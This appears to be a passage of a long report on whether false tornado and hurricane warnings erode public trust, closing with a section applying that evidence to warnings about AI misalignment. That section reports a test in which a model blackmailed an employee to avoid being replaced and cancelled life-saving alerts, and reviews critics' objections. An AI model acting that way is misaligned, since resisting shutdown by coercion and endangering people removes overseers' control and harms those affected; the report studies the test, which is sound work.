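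Matching survey answers to official archives solves part of this problem, because distrust today can't change how many false alarms the NWS recorded last year. If people in places with more errors see the warnings as less accurate, the errors are probably the cause. But the recorded errors explain only part of what people perceive. Distrust, or a general suspicion of government, could explain much of the rest, and the link between perceived accuracy and trust may come from that part.

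Researchers could try a method called instrumental variables, using only the differences in perceived accuracy that the local false-alarm record predicts and checking whether these go with differences in trust. This works badly if the record barely predicts perceptions, because the standard error grows by a factor of roughly one over the correlation between the two. That correlation was 0.075 in the telephone survey, so the standard error would be about 13 times as large. A survey of 4,000 people would be about as informative as an ordinary correlation among two dozen. The method also fails if places with many false alarms have less trust for some other reason, such as poor local television coverage.

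Experiments avoid the problem by randomly assigning people to receive false alarms. The road-salting task is good evidence that false alarms can reduce trust, at least in a game. But higher trust did not lead to greater compliance in that task, since the group with the most trust complied least.

Trust can also change without any change in accuracy. In the two experiments in *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, people trusted warnings that stated the chance of a tornado more than warnings that showed only the warned area on a map. They also better understood how likely a tornado was. Some of the distrust attributed to false alarms may therefore be due to warnings that sound too certain.

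### Interviewing the same people twice

A panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly, could measure trust before and after a false alarm. Some panel members would be inside the warned area and others just outside it, largely by luck. The effect of the false alarm on trust would be

effect = change in trust inside the warned area − change in trust outside it

If trust on a five-point scale fell from 4.0 to 3.8 inside the area and from 4.0 to 3.95 outside, the effect would be −0.15. Subtracting the outside change removes the effect of anything that affected everyone, such as a national news story about forecasting errors. Researchers could also use the panel to test the reverse direction, by checking whether people with low trust in the first interview later recall more false alarms than neighbours under the same warnings. In a third interview, after another warning, they could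 ask people what they actually did.

The University of Oklahoma has had a suitable panel, M-SISNet, which Silva and colleagues describe as having about 2,000 Oklahoma residents. *Thinking Outside the Polygon* used it after the storms of April 29 and May 9, 2016, but the questions were about who thought they had received a warning, not how the storms changed people's trust.

If a panel had 2,000 people spread over Oklahoma's 77 counties, and each warning covered about a quarter of a county, an average warning would include six or seven panel members. Detecting a 0.15-point fall in trust would take roughly 220 members who had been in false-alarm areas, if trust varies about as much as it did in the 2017 national survey and people's answers are moderately stable over time. Researchers would have to combine about 35 false alarms to reach that number, which is feasible over several seasons.

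Later data collection has mostly had other aims. Ripberger's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists many papers since 2015 on how people receive, understand and respond to warnings, but none with a title about false alarms and trust. It also lists a 2024–2029 federal grant to collect data over time on flood risks. NOAA's *Tornado Tales* (2025), the latest report on the online form that Harvey and Sharpe used, covers 480 responses between May 2024 and June 2025. People fill in that form anonymously after an event, so it isn't suited to tracking how one person's trust changes after a false alarm.

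*VigiFlood* (2020) compared respondents' answers before and after they played a game about flood alerts, rather than before and after a real false alarm. Before playing, about 18% of respondents in France said they became less vigilant after what they perceived as a false alert, and 59% said they were always vigilant. After playing, 68% intended to be always vigilant. This might mean that people forgive false alarms more readily once they understand why alerts are uncertain. But many respondents had recently lived through serious floods, and the published percentages fit a sample of just 34 people, in which case the rise from 59% to 68% was a difference of three people.

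## Investigations after deadly tornadoes

After a deadly tornado, investigators can ask survivors how they responded to a warning that came true. The most thorough inquiries followed the tornado that hit Joplin, Missouri, a city of about 50,000 people, on May 22, 2011. It was an EF5, the highest rating, and killed 161 people, more than any other US tornado since official records began in 1950.

Many survivors of the Joplin tornado said they had heard too many sirens to take the first one seriously. Their accounts are the most vivid field evidence for a cry-wolf effect, but they don't fit well with the city's records, which show that Joplin had sounded its sirens only three times since the start of 2007, apart from weekly tests.

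### Two warnings and two sirens

In *Technical Investigation of the May 22, 2011, Tornado in Joplin, Missouri*, Kuligowski, Lombardo and colleagues (2014) reconstructed the day's events for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement and engineering agency. Joplin had 25 outdoor sirens. The city's written policy was to sound them for a tornado sighting, a tornado warning in any of three nearby counties, or sustained winds of at least 75 mph, but in practice the emergency manager decided case by case. The sirens gave the same continuous three-minute tone for every kind of windstorm, with no spoken message or all-clear.

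| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:30 p.m. | The Storm Prediction Center issues a tornado watch that includes Joplin |
| 5:09 p.m. | Forecasters issue a tornado warning for a storm to the north, covering only the northeast of the city |
| 5:11 p.m. | The sirens sound across Joplin |
| 5:17 p.m. | Forecasters issue a warning for the storm that will hit, covering all of Joplin, but the sirens stay silent |
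| 5:34 p.m. | The tornado touches down southwest of the city |
| 5:38 p.m. | The sirens sound again as the tornado moves into western Joplin |
| About 5:50 p.m. | The tornado leaves the city |

The 5:17 warning gave a good lead time of 17 minutes before touchdown, but the sirens didn't sound again until 21 minutes after the warning. The National Weather Service's *NWS Central Region Service Assessment Joplin, Missouri, Tornado* (2011) explains that officials had only just sounded them and hesitated to repeat the alert. Some local agencies had also adapted their alert systems partly to avoid tiring the public with overlapping warnings. Officials' worry that people would stop responding to frequent alerts may therefore have helped delay the sirens, whether or not false alarms had actually weakened the public's response.

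People who checked the news after the first siren mostly heard about the northern storm. One man heard on television that the danger was seven miles away and went out to the porch with his family to smoke a cigar. The tornado destroyed the house just as they reached the top of the basement stairs.

### What survivors told the investigators

The Weather Service sent a team to Joplin from June 7 to 9, about two weeks after the tornado. The team did nearly 100 interviews, including more than 60 with survivors, and based its analysis of public response on 54 residents. Interviewers worked from a list of topics but let people decide what was important.

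Most of these residents first learned of the danger from the sirens, and most did not shelter straight away. They looked at the sky, turned on the television or waited for something more definite. The team counted between two and nine danger signals before each person took shelter. It usually took something out of the ordinary to persuade them, such as the sight of the tornado, a broadcaster pleading with viewers to take cover, or the second siren.

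A very large number of people told the team that frequent sirens had made them complacent. One said that "all sirens mean is there is a little more water in the gutter". Emergency managers were less likely to think the public was hearing too many warnings, and local media staff were divided.

NIST had a larger sample of 168 survivors. Some came forward after public appeals, and investigators sought out the others. Kuligowski and colleagues analysed the 140 who had decided for themselves whether to shelter, leaving out people who had followed instructions from someone in charge. About 16% didn't know a tornado was coming until someone called them or the tornado arrived. Another 61% knew of the threat but couldn't confirm it until they saw or heard the tornado. Only 17% took shelter in response to the first information they received.

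False alarms were one of several reasons people didn't feel at risk. Many believed that tornadoes always move northeast, or that storms split and pass around Joplin. The sky looked harmless when the first siren sounded, and rain later hid the funnel. Even people who fully trusted the forecasters could have stayed where they were, because the forecasts they heard were about a storm that was going to miss them.

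### How many people actually ignored the warnings?

Paul and Stimers, in *Tornado Warnings and Tornado Fatalities*, surveyed 107 people who had been in Joplin that evening. They found that 96 had been aware of a warning and that 76 of those 96 (79%) took shelter.

Of the other 20, nine said they hadn't believed the warnings, five said warnings were so common that they hesitated to respond, five hadn't realised the threat was imminent, two had no time, two misunderstood the instructions and two were in their cars. So only about 5% of the people who received a warning both failed to shelter and mentioned how common warnings were.

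This seems to contradict the federal inquiries mainly because Paul and Stimers counted people who eventually sheltered, while the Weather Service and NIST looked at how long people waited. The emergency manager told Paul and Stimers that residents paid little attention to the first sirens but that many took shelter after the second. The survey also includes many people in less danger, since just over half of the respondents came from outside the tornado's path.

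A later statistical analysis of Joplin survivors' answers found four significant predictors of compliance: how many sources people received the warning from, whether they were at home, past experience of tornadoes, and gender. The analysis could not test the effect of the local false alarm ratio (FAR), because people in the same city experience practically the same ratio.

### Joplin's record of false alarms

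Kuligowski and colleagues counted 18 tornado warnings for all or part of Joplin between July 2005 and late May 2011. Tornadoes were confirmed for only four of them, a FAR of 78%. In the five years before the disaster, 11 of 12 warnings (92%) were false alarms.

The 92% is not very unusual for so few warnings. At the Springfield forecast office, which serves Joplin, 77% of warnings were normally false. If each warning had that chance of being false, a run of 12 would include at least 11 false alarms about one time in five. Over the longer period, Joplin's FAR was close to the national average of 75%, so if false alarms made people slow to respond there, they should do the same in much of the country.

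People who strictly matched their response rate to the past accuracy of warnings would have responded to between 8% and 22% of them, depending on which period they went by. In the NIST sample, 17% sheltered early, which is within that range, though possibly by coincidence. The early responders included three people with basements who sheltered at almost every siren, and seven who were afraid of tornadoes and had been watching the weather for hours. Neither group was responding in proportion to past accuracy. By the time the tornado arrived, nearly everyone in the sample had decided to shelter, far more than matching predicts.

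The siren record is very different from the warning record. According to Joplin's emergency manager, the sirens sounded for damaging winds in January 2007, for a weak tornado just outside the city in May 2008, and for winds above 85 mph in May 2009. They didn't sound again until the day of the disaster. All three were real storms, although none brought a tornado into Joplin. *Emergency Communications, Public Response, and Tornado Deaths and Injuries* (Kuligowski, 2013), a presentation to NIST's advisory committee, concluded that there was no evidence of a high false alarm rate for the sirens, despite what the public believed.

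Residents said that they heard sirens all the time, probably in part because Joplin tested them every Monday morning, weather permitting, using the same tone as in an emergency. That comes to more than 200 tests between January 2007 and the tornado. PreventionWeb reports that Kuligowski later said these tests and the high FAR of tornado warnings contributed to distrust in the sirens. Residents may also have been remembering earlier decades or the sirens of neighbouring towns, which each had their own rules.

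If the siren tests were to blame, more accurate forecasts would have done little to restore trust in the sirens. Using a different siren sound for tests might have helped more. Surveys can also mislead, because people who complain of false alarms may be thinking of something the National Weather Service never issued.

### Would people have acted sooner in a town with fewer false alarms?

None of the Joplin inquiries included a comparison town, so they can't show whether false alarms weakened the public's response. If people in a town with a lower false alarm ratio, say 40%, also step outside to look at the sky, false alarms can't be the main reason people do it.

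In *Public Warning Response Following Tornadoes in New Orleans, LA, and Springfield, MO*, Donner, Rodriguez and Diaz interviewed 40 people after tornadoes in early 2006. Warnings are common around Springfield, about an hour's drive from Joplin, and one resident spoke of "numbness" to them. But people in New Orleans, which rarely has tornadoes, also doubted that the storm would produce one. A couple who had somewhere to shelter did nothing because earlier storms had been harmless. This might be a cry-wolf effect, or they may just have assumed that this storm would be harmless too.

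*Tornado Warnings in Three Southern States* (2012), which also relies on interviews, lists false alarms and ambiguous sirens among the influences on response, along with social networks, language, local myths, how specific the warning is and what nearby businesses do. Interviews are good at uncovering such influences, including some that no regression on county records would include. For example, one man in Joplin became worried when a restaurant shut its doors and turned him away, then relaxed when a second restaurant seated him. But interviews can't measure how much each influence matters.

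Hindsight is another problem. Someone who ignored a siren and nearly died has to explain that decision, and "they go off all the time" is an easy explanation. Fisher (2011) reported for the Associated Press in September that residents had been slow to react "partially because of decades of false alarms". NIST seems to have still been recruiting interviewees that October, so some of them may have read this explanation before giving their own.

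The Weather Service concluded that perceived false alarms, the credibility of warnings and complacency appeared to be related, but it did not guarantee that fewer false alarms would change how people respond.

Investigators also couldn't interview the people who died. Kuligowski and colleagues could not establish what warnings the victims had received, and assumed that they had delayed for reasons similar to the survivors'. Ignored warnings seem to explain only part of the death toll. Of the 71 people who died in houses and apartments, investigators knew where 30 had been, and 20 of those were in an interior space on the lowest floor, the officially recommended place to shelter in a home without a basement. The 30 may not be typical, since the other victims may more often have been alone or caught by surprise. Still, many people clearly followed the official advice and died anyway. Only 17%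 of the damaged homes had even a partial basement, and NIST found no evidence that anyone died underground.

### Did false alarms cost lives in Alabama?

James Spann, a television forecaster in Birmingham, Alabama, has argued that false alarms led to deaths in the tornadoes of April 2011, a month before the Joplin tornado. This is plausible because 83% of the Birmingham forecast office's tornado warnings before the outbreak were false alarms.

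Cho and Kurdzo's estimates associate the office's later improvement to a FAR of 58% with about 13% fewer casualties. The tornadoes of April 27 killed about 250 people in Alabama, so a FAR of 58% beforehand might have saved roughly 30 of them, though the uncertainty in the estimate allows for 15 to 50.

This calculation applies Birmingham's record to the whole state and assumes that false alarms cause the extra casualties, which the models haven't established. Its result may also be too high for the most violent tornadoes, because sheltering above ground gives less protection against them. Even so, it is much easier to defend the claim that false alarms caused *some* of the deaths than the claim that they were the main reason so many people died. Better evidence would need to show whether the victims received a warning, whether they dismissed it because of earlier false alarms, and whether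 they had anywhere safe to go.

### Impact-based warnings

According to Senesac's *Tragedy at Joplin*, a history written for the Weather Service, the April outbreak had already convinced the agency that its messages needed something more to be effective. After Joplin, the assessment team recommended a simple warning system with levels based on the damage a storm could do. This would give people an unusual signal for the worst tornadoes without reducing the share of tornadoes detected. Several residents had asked for the same thing, and one suggested having a regular warning and a "panic button" warning.

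The Weather Service began testing such impact-based warnings in Kansas and Missouri in 2012. An ordinary tornado warning now states whether radar indicated a tornado or someone observed one, and forecasters can add a label for considerable or catastrophic damage. Adding this information is a different remedy from issuing fewer warnings, although the national FAR also fell after 2012.

A higher level of warning probably wouldn't have helped western Joplin much. The forecasters on duty said they first recognised the tornado's size and strength at about 5:40, when it was already destroying homes there. People further east might have gained a few minutes. Different levels of warning could also make the cry-wolf problem worse for ordinary warnings, if people learn to wait for the highest level before they move.

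Evidence on whether these labels improve response is mixed, and it mostly concerns perceptions and intentions. A tornado emergency, the most severe alert, made Othling's respondents more willing to shelter immediately. But *Tornadoes Without Warning*, which includes a survey of 287 Knox County residents, found that when forecasters added a milder label, "tornado possible", to a severe thunderstorm warning, it did little to change how likely people thought a tornado was. More people received that warning than the earlier tornado watch, probably because a separate label for destructive damage triggered an alert on their phones.

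## Hurricane evacuations after earlier false alarms

Most tornado studies recorded each person's response to a single warning. Hurricanes sometimes threaten the same coast twice in one summer, so researchers have asked the same people what they did before and after a false alarm. These studies found that most people who leave unnecessarily for one hurricane also leave for the next. A few results weakly suggest a cry-wolf effect, and nobody has ruled out a small one.

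### Bertha and Fran

In July 1996, early forecasts showed Hurricane Bertha making landfall in South Carolina. The governor ordered people to leave the coast, but the storm hit North Carolina instead. Eight weeks later, the governor issued a very similar order for Hurricane Fran, which also made landfall in North Carolina.

Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, geographers at the University of South Carolina, used the two storms to study the cry-wolf effect. Dow described the work in *Crying Wolf* (1998), an online talk for emergency managers. The team arrived less than two weeks after Fran and interviewed residents for five to ten minutes each at the entrances of grocery and discount stores. The response rate was about 75%. The South Carolina sample was 128 people in Hilton Head, on the state's southern coast, and 143 in Myrtle Beach, on its northern coast.

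Of these residents, 42% left for Bertha and 60% left for Fran, the stronger storm. About 76% did the same thing both times. If everyone answered for both storms, these figures imply that about 21% stayed for Bertha but left for Fran, while only 3% did the reverse. Roughly 93% of the people who left for Bertha therefore left again for Fran.

The rise from 42% to 60% isn't by itself evidence against a cry-wolf effect. Fran was more dangerous than Bertha, and perhaps 70% of people would have left if Bertha had never threatened them. Dow and Cutter therefore also asked people why they left or stayed.

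The reasons for leaving hardly changed between the storms. The governor's order and media reports were about equally important, and many people mentioned household matters such as children, pets or work. Those who stayed mostly thought that a direct hit was unlikely, that it wouldn't be severe, or that their home was safe.

When Dow and Cutter asked whether people would evacuate for another hurricane, 48% said it depended, about a third said yes and 21% said no. Only a few of those who said no blamed false alarms, though one complained that "government leaders cried wolf too often". Only 19% of those who said no, or about 4% of the whole sample, had left for either storm. Dow concluded that false alarms played only a minor role.

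Dow also wrote that officials had lost significant credibility. Only 6% to 8% of people named the governor's office as their most reliable source, compared with 15% to 18% for the Weather Channel. But all the interviews took place after Fran, so residents may have preferred the Weather Channel all along.

### A comparison with North Carolina

*Hurricanes Bertha and Fran in North and South Carolina* (Baker, 1997) reports a larger survey of the same storms that included people for whom Bertha was not a false alarm. The survey interviewed 815 residents by telephone, about half in the Myrtle Beach area of South Carolina and half in southeastern North Carolina, where both storms hit. If unneeded evacuations discourage people from evacuating again, those who left for Bertha should have been less likely to leave for Fran in South Carolina than in North Carolina.

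| | South Carolina (Bertha missed) | North Carolina (Bertha struck) |
|---|---|---|
| Left for Bertha | 34% | 44% |
| Left for Fran | 49% | 57% |
| Left for Fran, of those who left for Bertha | 89% | 91% |
| Left for Fran, of those who stayed for Bertha | 29% | 28% |

The difference between 89% and 91% could easily be due to chance. With roughly 126 Bertha evacuees in South Carolina and 160 in North Carolina, the 95% interval for the difference runs from nine points lower in South Carolina to five points higher. A large cry-wolf effect would probably have shown up. Fran's forecast track was also shifting toward North Carolina, which gave people there more reason to leave and should have widened the gap.

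Among people who had stayed for Bertha, about the same share left for Fran in both states. So there is also no sign that the false alarm discouraged them from leaving by teaching them that staying was safe.

This is some of the best evidence against a strong effect, though it has weaknesses. The interviews took place in January 1997, four months after Fran, and people may have remembered their two decisions as more consistent than they were. The two states also handled evacuations differently, since North Carolina left the decision to each county.

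The gap between 89% and 29% shows how much evacuees and stayers differ to begin with, not that an unneeded evacuation triples a person's chance of leaving next time. Some people live closer to the sea or in weaker houses, and Baker found that those who thought their home unsafe in a strong hurricane were about twice as likely to leave for Bertha. People who evacuated unnecessarily were already willing to evacuate, so comparing them with everyone else can easily hide a cry-wolf effect.

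### Six storms in Horry County

Dow and Cutter (2000), in *South Carolina's Response to Hurricane Floyd*, followed 123 residents of Horry County, which includes Myrtle Beach, through six storms that narrowly missed the South Carolina coast and came ashore further north. They interviewed the residents in 1998 and sent them a questionnaire in late 1999.

| Storm | Date | Highest wind speed | Left home |
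|---|---|---|---|
| Bertha | July 1996 | 115 mph | 38% |
| Fran | August–September 1996 | 121 mph | 46% |
| Bonnie | August 1998 | 115 mph | 44% |
| Dennis | August–September 1999 | 104 mph | 17% |
| Floyd | September 1999 | 155 mph | 84% |
| Irene | October 1999 | 109 mph | 7% |

These residents' evacuation rates mostly follow the strength of the storm. They don't fall steadily over time, as they should if every near miss made people less willing to leave. After four near misses in just over three years, 84% left for Floyd, whereas a strict probability matcher who had learned only from those four storms would have stayed at home.

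Evacuation did not consistently fall between storms of similar strength. Bertha and Bonnie had the same top wind speed, and slightly more people left for Bonnie, even though it came after two false alarms. Dennis and Irene were also similar in strength, but 17% left for Dennis and only 7% for Irene. Floyd came between them, and the roads were so crowded that driving 100 miles sometimes took over 15 hours. That may have discouraged people from leaving for Irene, but the difference is only about a dozen people, and Dennis and Irene may have threatened Horry County to different degrees.

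The 84% is probably too high for the county as a whole, since people who answer repeated questionnaires about hurricanes are likely to be unusually worried about them. In a separate telephone survey of 536 coastal residents, 62% of those from Horry County had evacuated for Floyd, which is still high for a place that the last four storms had missed.

Some residents did distrust the forecasts because of the near misses. Four of the 15 panel members who explained why they stayed for Floyd cited past experience. But in the telephone survey, 17% of those who left gave past experience as their main reason, compared with 7% of those who stayed. Many people on the southern coast remembered Hurricane Hugo, which devastated the Charleston area in 1989. More than 80% of each sample thought that evacuating for Floyd was right given the uncertainty about its track.

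A drop in evacuation rates between hurricanes decades apart does not necessarily mean that the public has grown complacent. A National Academies report on Hugo found that 89% of residents in areas under evacuation orders had left. For Hurricane Dorian in 2019, Horry County's emergency coordinator put the figure at between 15% and 40%, depending on the area, according to SCETV, a South Carolina public broadcaster. The drop fits a cry-wolf effect, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Hugo was more frightening. The Dorian figure is also an official's estimate on the evening of the storm, while the Hugo figure comes from asking people afterwards.

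The Federal Highway Administration's *Getting People to Evacuate* quotes a Florida planning study that found the same people leave promptly or slowly depending on the threat. If that's right, researchers can learn little about trust from changes in evacuation between storms unless they account for how dangerous each storm seemed at the time.

### Reviews of many hurricanes

In a 1991 review of 15 studies of 12 hurricanes between 1960 and 1990, Baker concluded that a large majority of people who leave home needlessly for one hurricane will leave again when another threatens. Baker also found that past hurricane experience was a poor predictor of evacuation. There could still be a cry-wolf effect, for example if 89% leave again when 95% would have left without the false alarm.

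The main later review, *Who Leaves and Who Stays* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016), is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 38 studies of real evacuations and 11 of hypothetical ones. Official warnings, living in a mobile home or a high-risk area, seeing others leave and expecting severe personal harm all consistently predicted evacuation. According to *Factors that influence an individual's decision to evacuate before a hurricane* (Mensour, 2024), the review found that a previous unnecessary evacuation did not influence later decisions.

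That summary sounds firmer than the results in an earlier version of the analysis, Huang's 2014 dissertation, *Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita*. Only five studies, with 2,055 people in total, had measured earlier unnecessary evacuations. Their average correlation with evacuating was −0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.04. Huang counted four of the five results as negative.

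If half the people in a survey had once evacuated unnecessarily, and half of everyone surveyed left for the latest storm, a correlation of −0.06 would mean that people who had evacuated unnecessarily were six percentage points less likely to leave than the others. The interval runs from 15 points less likely to four points more likely. The same calculation gives a 36-point difference between people who received an official warning and people who didn't. Past unnecessary evacuations therefore affect the decision to leave much less than official warnings do, but their effect may not be zero.

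The five results vary more than chance would explain, from −0.16 to 0.15, so it would be misleading to treat them as a single survey of 2,055 people, in which a correlation of −0.06 would be statistically significant. False alarms may discourage people from evacuating after some storms and not others, or the studies may have asked different questions. If the studies compared people who had evacuated before with people who never had, the correlation would understate any cry-wolf effect.

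Huang left out studies that only asked people for their reasons, partly because people have poor insight into the causes of their own behavior. The reasons people give also vary widely between surveys. In Dow and Cutter's surveys, under 15% of households said they had relied on past experience, but in one by Brommer and Senkbeil, 83% said so. About 20% of Dow and Cutter's respondents said they relied on official warnings, while 48% of Baker's South Carolina evacuees gave officials' advice or orders as a reason for leaving before Hurricane Fran. Dow and Cutter may therefore have found that few people blamed false alarms partly because of how they asked.

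### Phone records

Mobile phone location data can show who left home without relying on people's memories. *Constructing Evacuation Evolution Patterns and Decisions Using Mobile Device Location Data* (2021) used more than 11 billion location records to determine whether 807,623 smartphone users in Florida evacuated for Hurricane Irma in 2017. *Evacuation destination choices during Hurricane Ian* (2026) started with records from 9.2 million devices to study where residents of Lee County, Florida, went in 2022. Each study covers a single storm, so neither can show how people respond after a false alarm.

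The most promising data come from the University of Virginia, where researchers compared the times of public warnings with the times people left for 25 storms between 2014 and 2022, according to WVTF's *UVA hopes to improve hurricane evacuation orders* (2024). Between 20% and 30% of the people in their data evacuated for Hurricane Dorian, and many started before the orders came.

None of these projects seems to have tested whether an unneeded evacuation makes people less likely to leave the next time. With 25 storms in nine years, some places must have faced several threats. Researchers could take a storm that missed and compare how many households just inside and just outside its evacuation zone left for the next storm. If false alarms discourage people, a smaller share of those inside should leave. The comparison would work best where the next evacuation order covers both groups.

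Phone data are precise enough for such comparisons. Popular Science's *Political rhetoric may impact your hurricane preparedness* describes an analysis of Hurricane Irma that found Trump voters were less likely to evacuate than Clinton voters of the same race, age, income and education who lived a quarter of a mile away. The two groups had evacuated at nearly the same rate before some commentators began playing down hurricane warnings. So people can become less willing to evacuate without experiencing more false alarms, and a study of false alarms would need to account for this.

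Recent surveys have mostly covered questions other than the effect of false alarms. For one described by PreventionWeb, researchers interviewed Floridians before and after Irma. Their preliminary analysis found that people's own sense of risk was the strongest predictor of leaving. Almost half of those who evacuated lived outside mandatory evacuation areas. *USF researchers turn to the public to improve hurricane evacuation messaging* (Matson, 2025) reports on a survey of people affected by hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. They were more likely to leave when forecasts were clear, specific to their area and direct about the expected impact.

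### Why hurricanes may differ from tornadoes

People have far longer to decide what to do about a hurricane than about a tornado. The National Hurricane Center issued its watch for Bertha about 65 hours before landfall and its watch for Fran about 45 hours before, while tornado warnings give people about 15 minutes on average. Someone in the path of a hurricane can distrust the forecast at first and still change their mind as the storm gets closer. In Hilton Head, some people put off leaving for Bertha because of a traffic jam, then stayed when it became clear that the storm would land much further north.

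Residents also see much more of the forecast for a hurricane than for a tornado. During a hurricane, a third of the Horry County panel left the Weather Channel on all day, and another third checked it every hour. They could watch a storm turn away, which makes an unneeded evacuation easier to forgive. After a false tornado warning, people may not know what the forecasters saw.

A hurricane that misses is still a real storm. Fran caused roughly $48.5 million of damage in South Carolina, according to the National Weather Service, so a family that had left might well have felt lucky rather than misled. But Dillon writes in *Close encounters* that narrowly escaping a disaster may or may not make people more likely to evacuate next time, depending partly on the kind of near miss. A family that comes home to a fallen tree learns something different from one that comes home to a dry street. PrepareCenter's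 *Briefing note false alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends clearing up the confusion between "false alarm" and "near miss" and being more open about why some warnings turn out to be false.

Official orders give people a reason to leave even if they doubt the forecast. In Baker's survey, 70% of South Carolina residents who heard that they had to leave because of Hurricane Fran did so, compared with 31% of those who heard nothing from officials. Some of this difference may exist because people already planning to leave paid more attention. Even so, a late order seems likely to keep more people at home than a past false alarm would. Before Hurricane Ian, Lee County reportedly issued its orders less than 36 hours before landfall, and nearly half of the storm's deaths occurred there.

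Evacuating for a hurricane costs much more than going to the basement for a tornado. Fran's evacuation cost South Carolina an estimated $15 million, including losses from tourists leaving. Under the cost-loss rule, households should therefore evacuate only when the chance of disaster is higher, and should pay close attention to each storm's strength and track. The Horry County panel behaved roughly this way. The high cost could make people resent false alarms more, but there is little sign of this apart from the low turnout for Irene.

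Most people face very few hurricane evacuations, and these may be years apart. No hurricane study seems to have compared evacuation with a county's official false alarm ratio (FAR), as the tornado surveys did. After two storms, a county's FAR can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and in Horry County it would have been 100% throughout. The hurricane studies therefore can't show whether people would respond differently at a FAR of 60% than at 80%.

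## What the field results suggest for warnings about AI misalignment

Some researchers and company leaders warn that advanced AI systems could become dangerously misaligned, meaning they would pursue aims their developers or users did not intend. Critics have begun to accuse these people of crying wolf. Nobody seems to have measured whether earlier AI warnings make people respond less to later ones, so the evidence has to come from other fields, such as weather. The weather results are a reason to doubt that a few failed warnings would make the public stop listening. But AI warnings differ from tornado warnings in ways that make a more precise prediction unreliable.

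### The accusation and the replies

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) complains that technology leaders have raised such alarms for years, about jobs as well as extinction, and that "none of that has come to pass". Jones thinks the public no longer knows what to believe, but gives no data for this. Jones still takes seriously the risk of rogue AI building bioweapons or attacking infrastructure, and thinks exaggeration distracts from it.

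Fat Tail Daily (2026), an investment newsletter, makes a similar accusation against Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei ran research at OpenAI in 2019, when that company held back its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. In 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and the newsletter calls such announcements a "recurring product launch strategy". However, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* points out that there was real evidence the second time, since Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. A weak first alarm doesn't make the second one false. (Both of these alarms were mainly about people misusing a model, which is a different danger from misalignment.)

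Other critics focus on motives. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, compares the latest warnings to the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and argues that a warning can be both true and good advertising. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that researchers with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

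That is a good answer to the claim that the warnings are a marketing plot, but it doesn't address Jones's complaint about failed predictions. Sincere people can raise a lot of false alarms. For example, roughly 70% of the National Weather Service's tornado warnings are false.

### The blackmail test

One of the most disputed demonstrations of misalignment is Anthropic's 2025 test of its model Claude Opus 4. The model worked for a fictional company and read emails revealing that an employee was having an affair. It also learned that the company planned to shut it down and replace it with an AI that had different goals. According to LawAI, a research institute, the model tried to blackmail the human decision-maker 96% of the time. In another scenario, the model controlled the company's emergency alerts, and in 65% of simulations it cancelled alerts that it knew would have saved someone's life.

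LawAI counts these results as support for long-standing warnings about AI, but critics called the blackmail scenario contrived. *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* objects that the researchers told the model it had already tried ethical approaches and failed, and that the emails read like a corporate thriller. Anthropic acknowledged in its safety documentation that it designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement.

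Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, writing from inside the UK government's AI Security Institute, criticise such research more broadly in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare it to attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes, when researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimp that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later reviewed recordings of another chimp and found that its trainers had unknowingly prompted its signs. Summerfield and colleagues want AI researchers to use fewer anecdotes and better control conditions, and say they want this because the risks deserve to be taken seriously.

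Whether the blackmail test was a false alarm depends on what the warning was about. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its propensity (what it tends to attempt). The same test could support a claim about either, or about future models, and each claim would be false for a different reason.

| Claim someone might draw from the test | What would make it a false alarm |
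|---|---|
| The model can blackmail someone in this scenario | Other researchers can't reproduce the result |
| The model tends to do this in ordinary work | Long use under similar pressure produces no such cases |
| Future models will do this and cause serious harm | Nothing, unless the claim includes a date or a level of capability |

The test is direct evidence for the first claim, and people who call it contrived mostly dispute the second. A demonstration of what a model can do is more like a tornado watch than a warning, and a watch isn't wrong about a town just because no tornado hits it.

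But the public may not distinguish between these claims. Some Oklahomans mistook other weather alerts for tornado warnings. Similarly, someone who reads a headline about blackmail could remember it as a prediction that chatbots would soon blackmail people, and later count it as a failed one.

The telephone survey of tornado counties found that some people use "false alarm" for a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, and others for a warning with no good reason behind it. Jones's complaint about failed predictions fits the first meaning, and more accurate forecasts would help with it. The complaint about contrived tests fits the second, and only better experiments would help with that.

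### Warnings that stay open for years

A tornado warning ends within the hour, but a warning about future AI may remain unresolved for years. One of Jones's targets is Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and put the chance that AI kills all humans within about ten years at 10%. Nobody can check that estimate until the mid-2030s, and even if it is exactly right, there is a 90% chance that AI will not have killed everyone by then. The false alarm ratio (FAR) is calculated from finished warnings, so nobody can compute one for warnings that are still unresolved.

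If a warning of extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so the record can only ever contain false alarms and warnings that are still open, however good the reasons for them were. Such a record needn't stop people from acting, since most of the Horry County panel evacuated for Hurricane Floyd after four misses in a row. But they could see that Floyd was much stronger than the earlier storms.

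Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that arguments for an AI catastrophe can't be proved wrong. This is nearly the opposite of Jones's complaint, and the two can't both be right about the same warning, because a warning that nothing could contradict can't have failed. Some warnings can be proved wrong, though. For example, Amodei has said that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, which gives a number and a deadline to check.

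AI warnings might remain more credible if they included a probability, since people in the road-salting and seasonal-forecast experiments paid attention to stated probabilities. But forecasters based those probabilities on long records of similar days. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes, and Jones treats the round numbers given for their probability as one more sign of hype.

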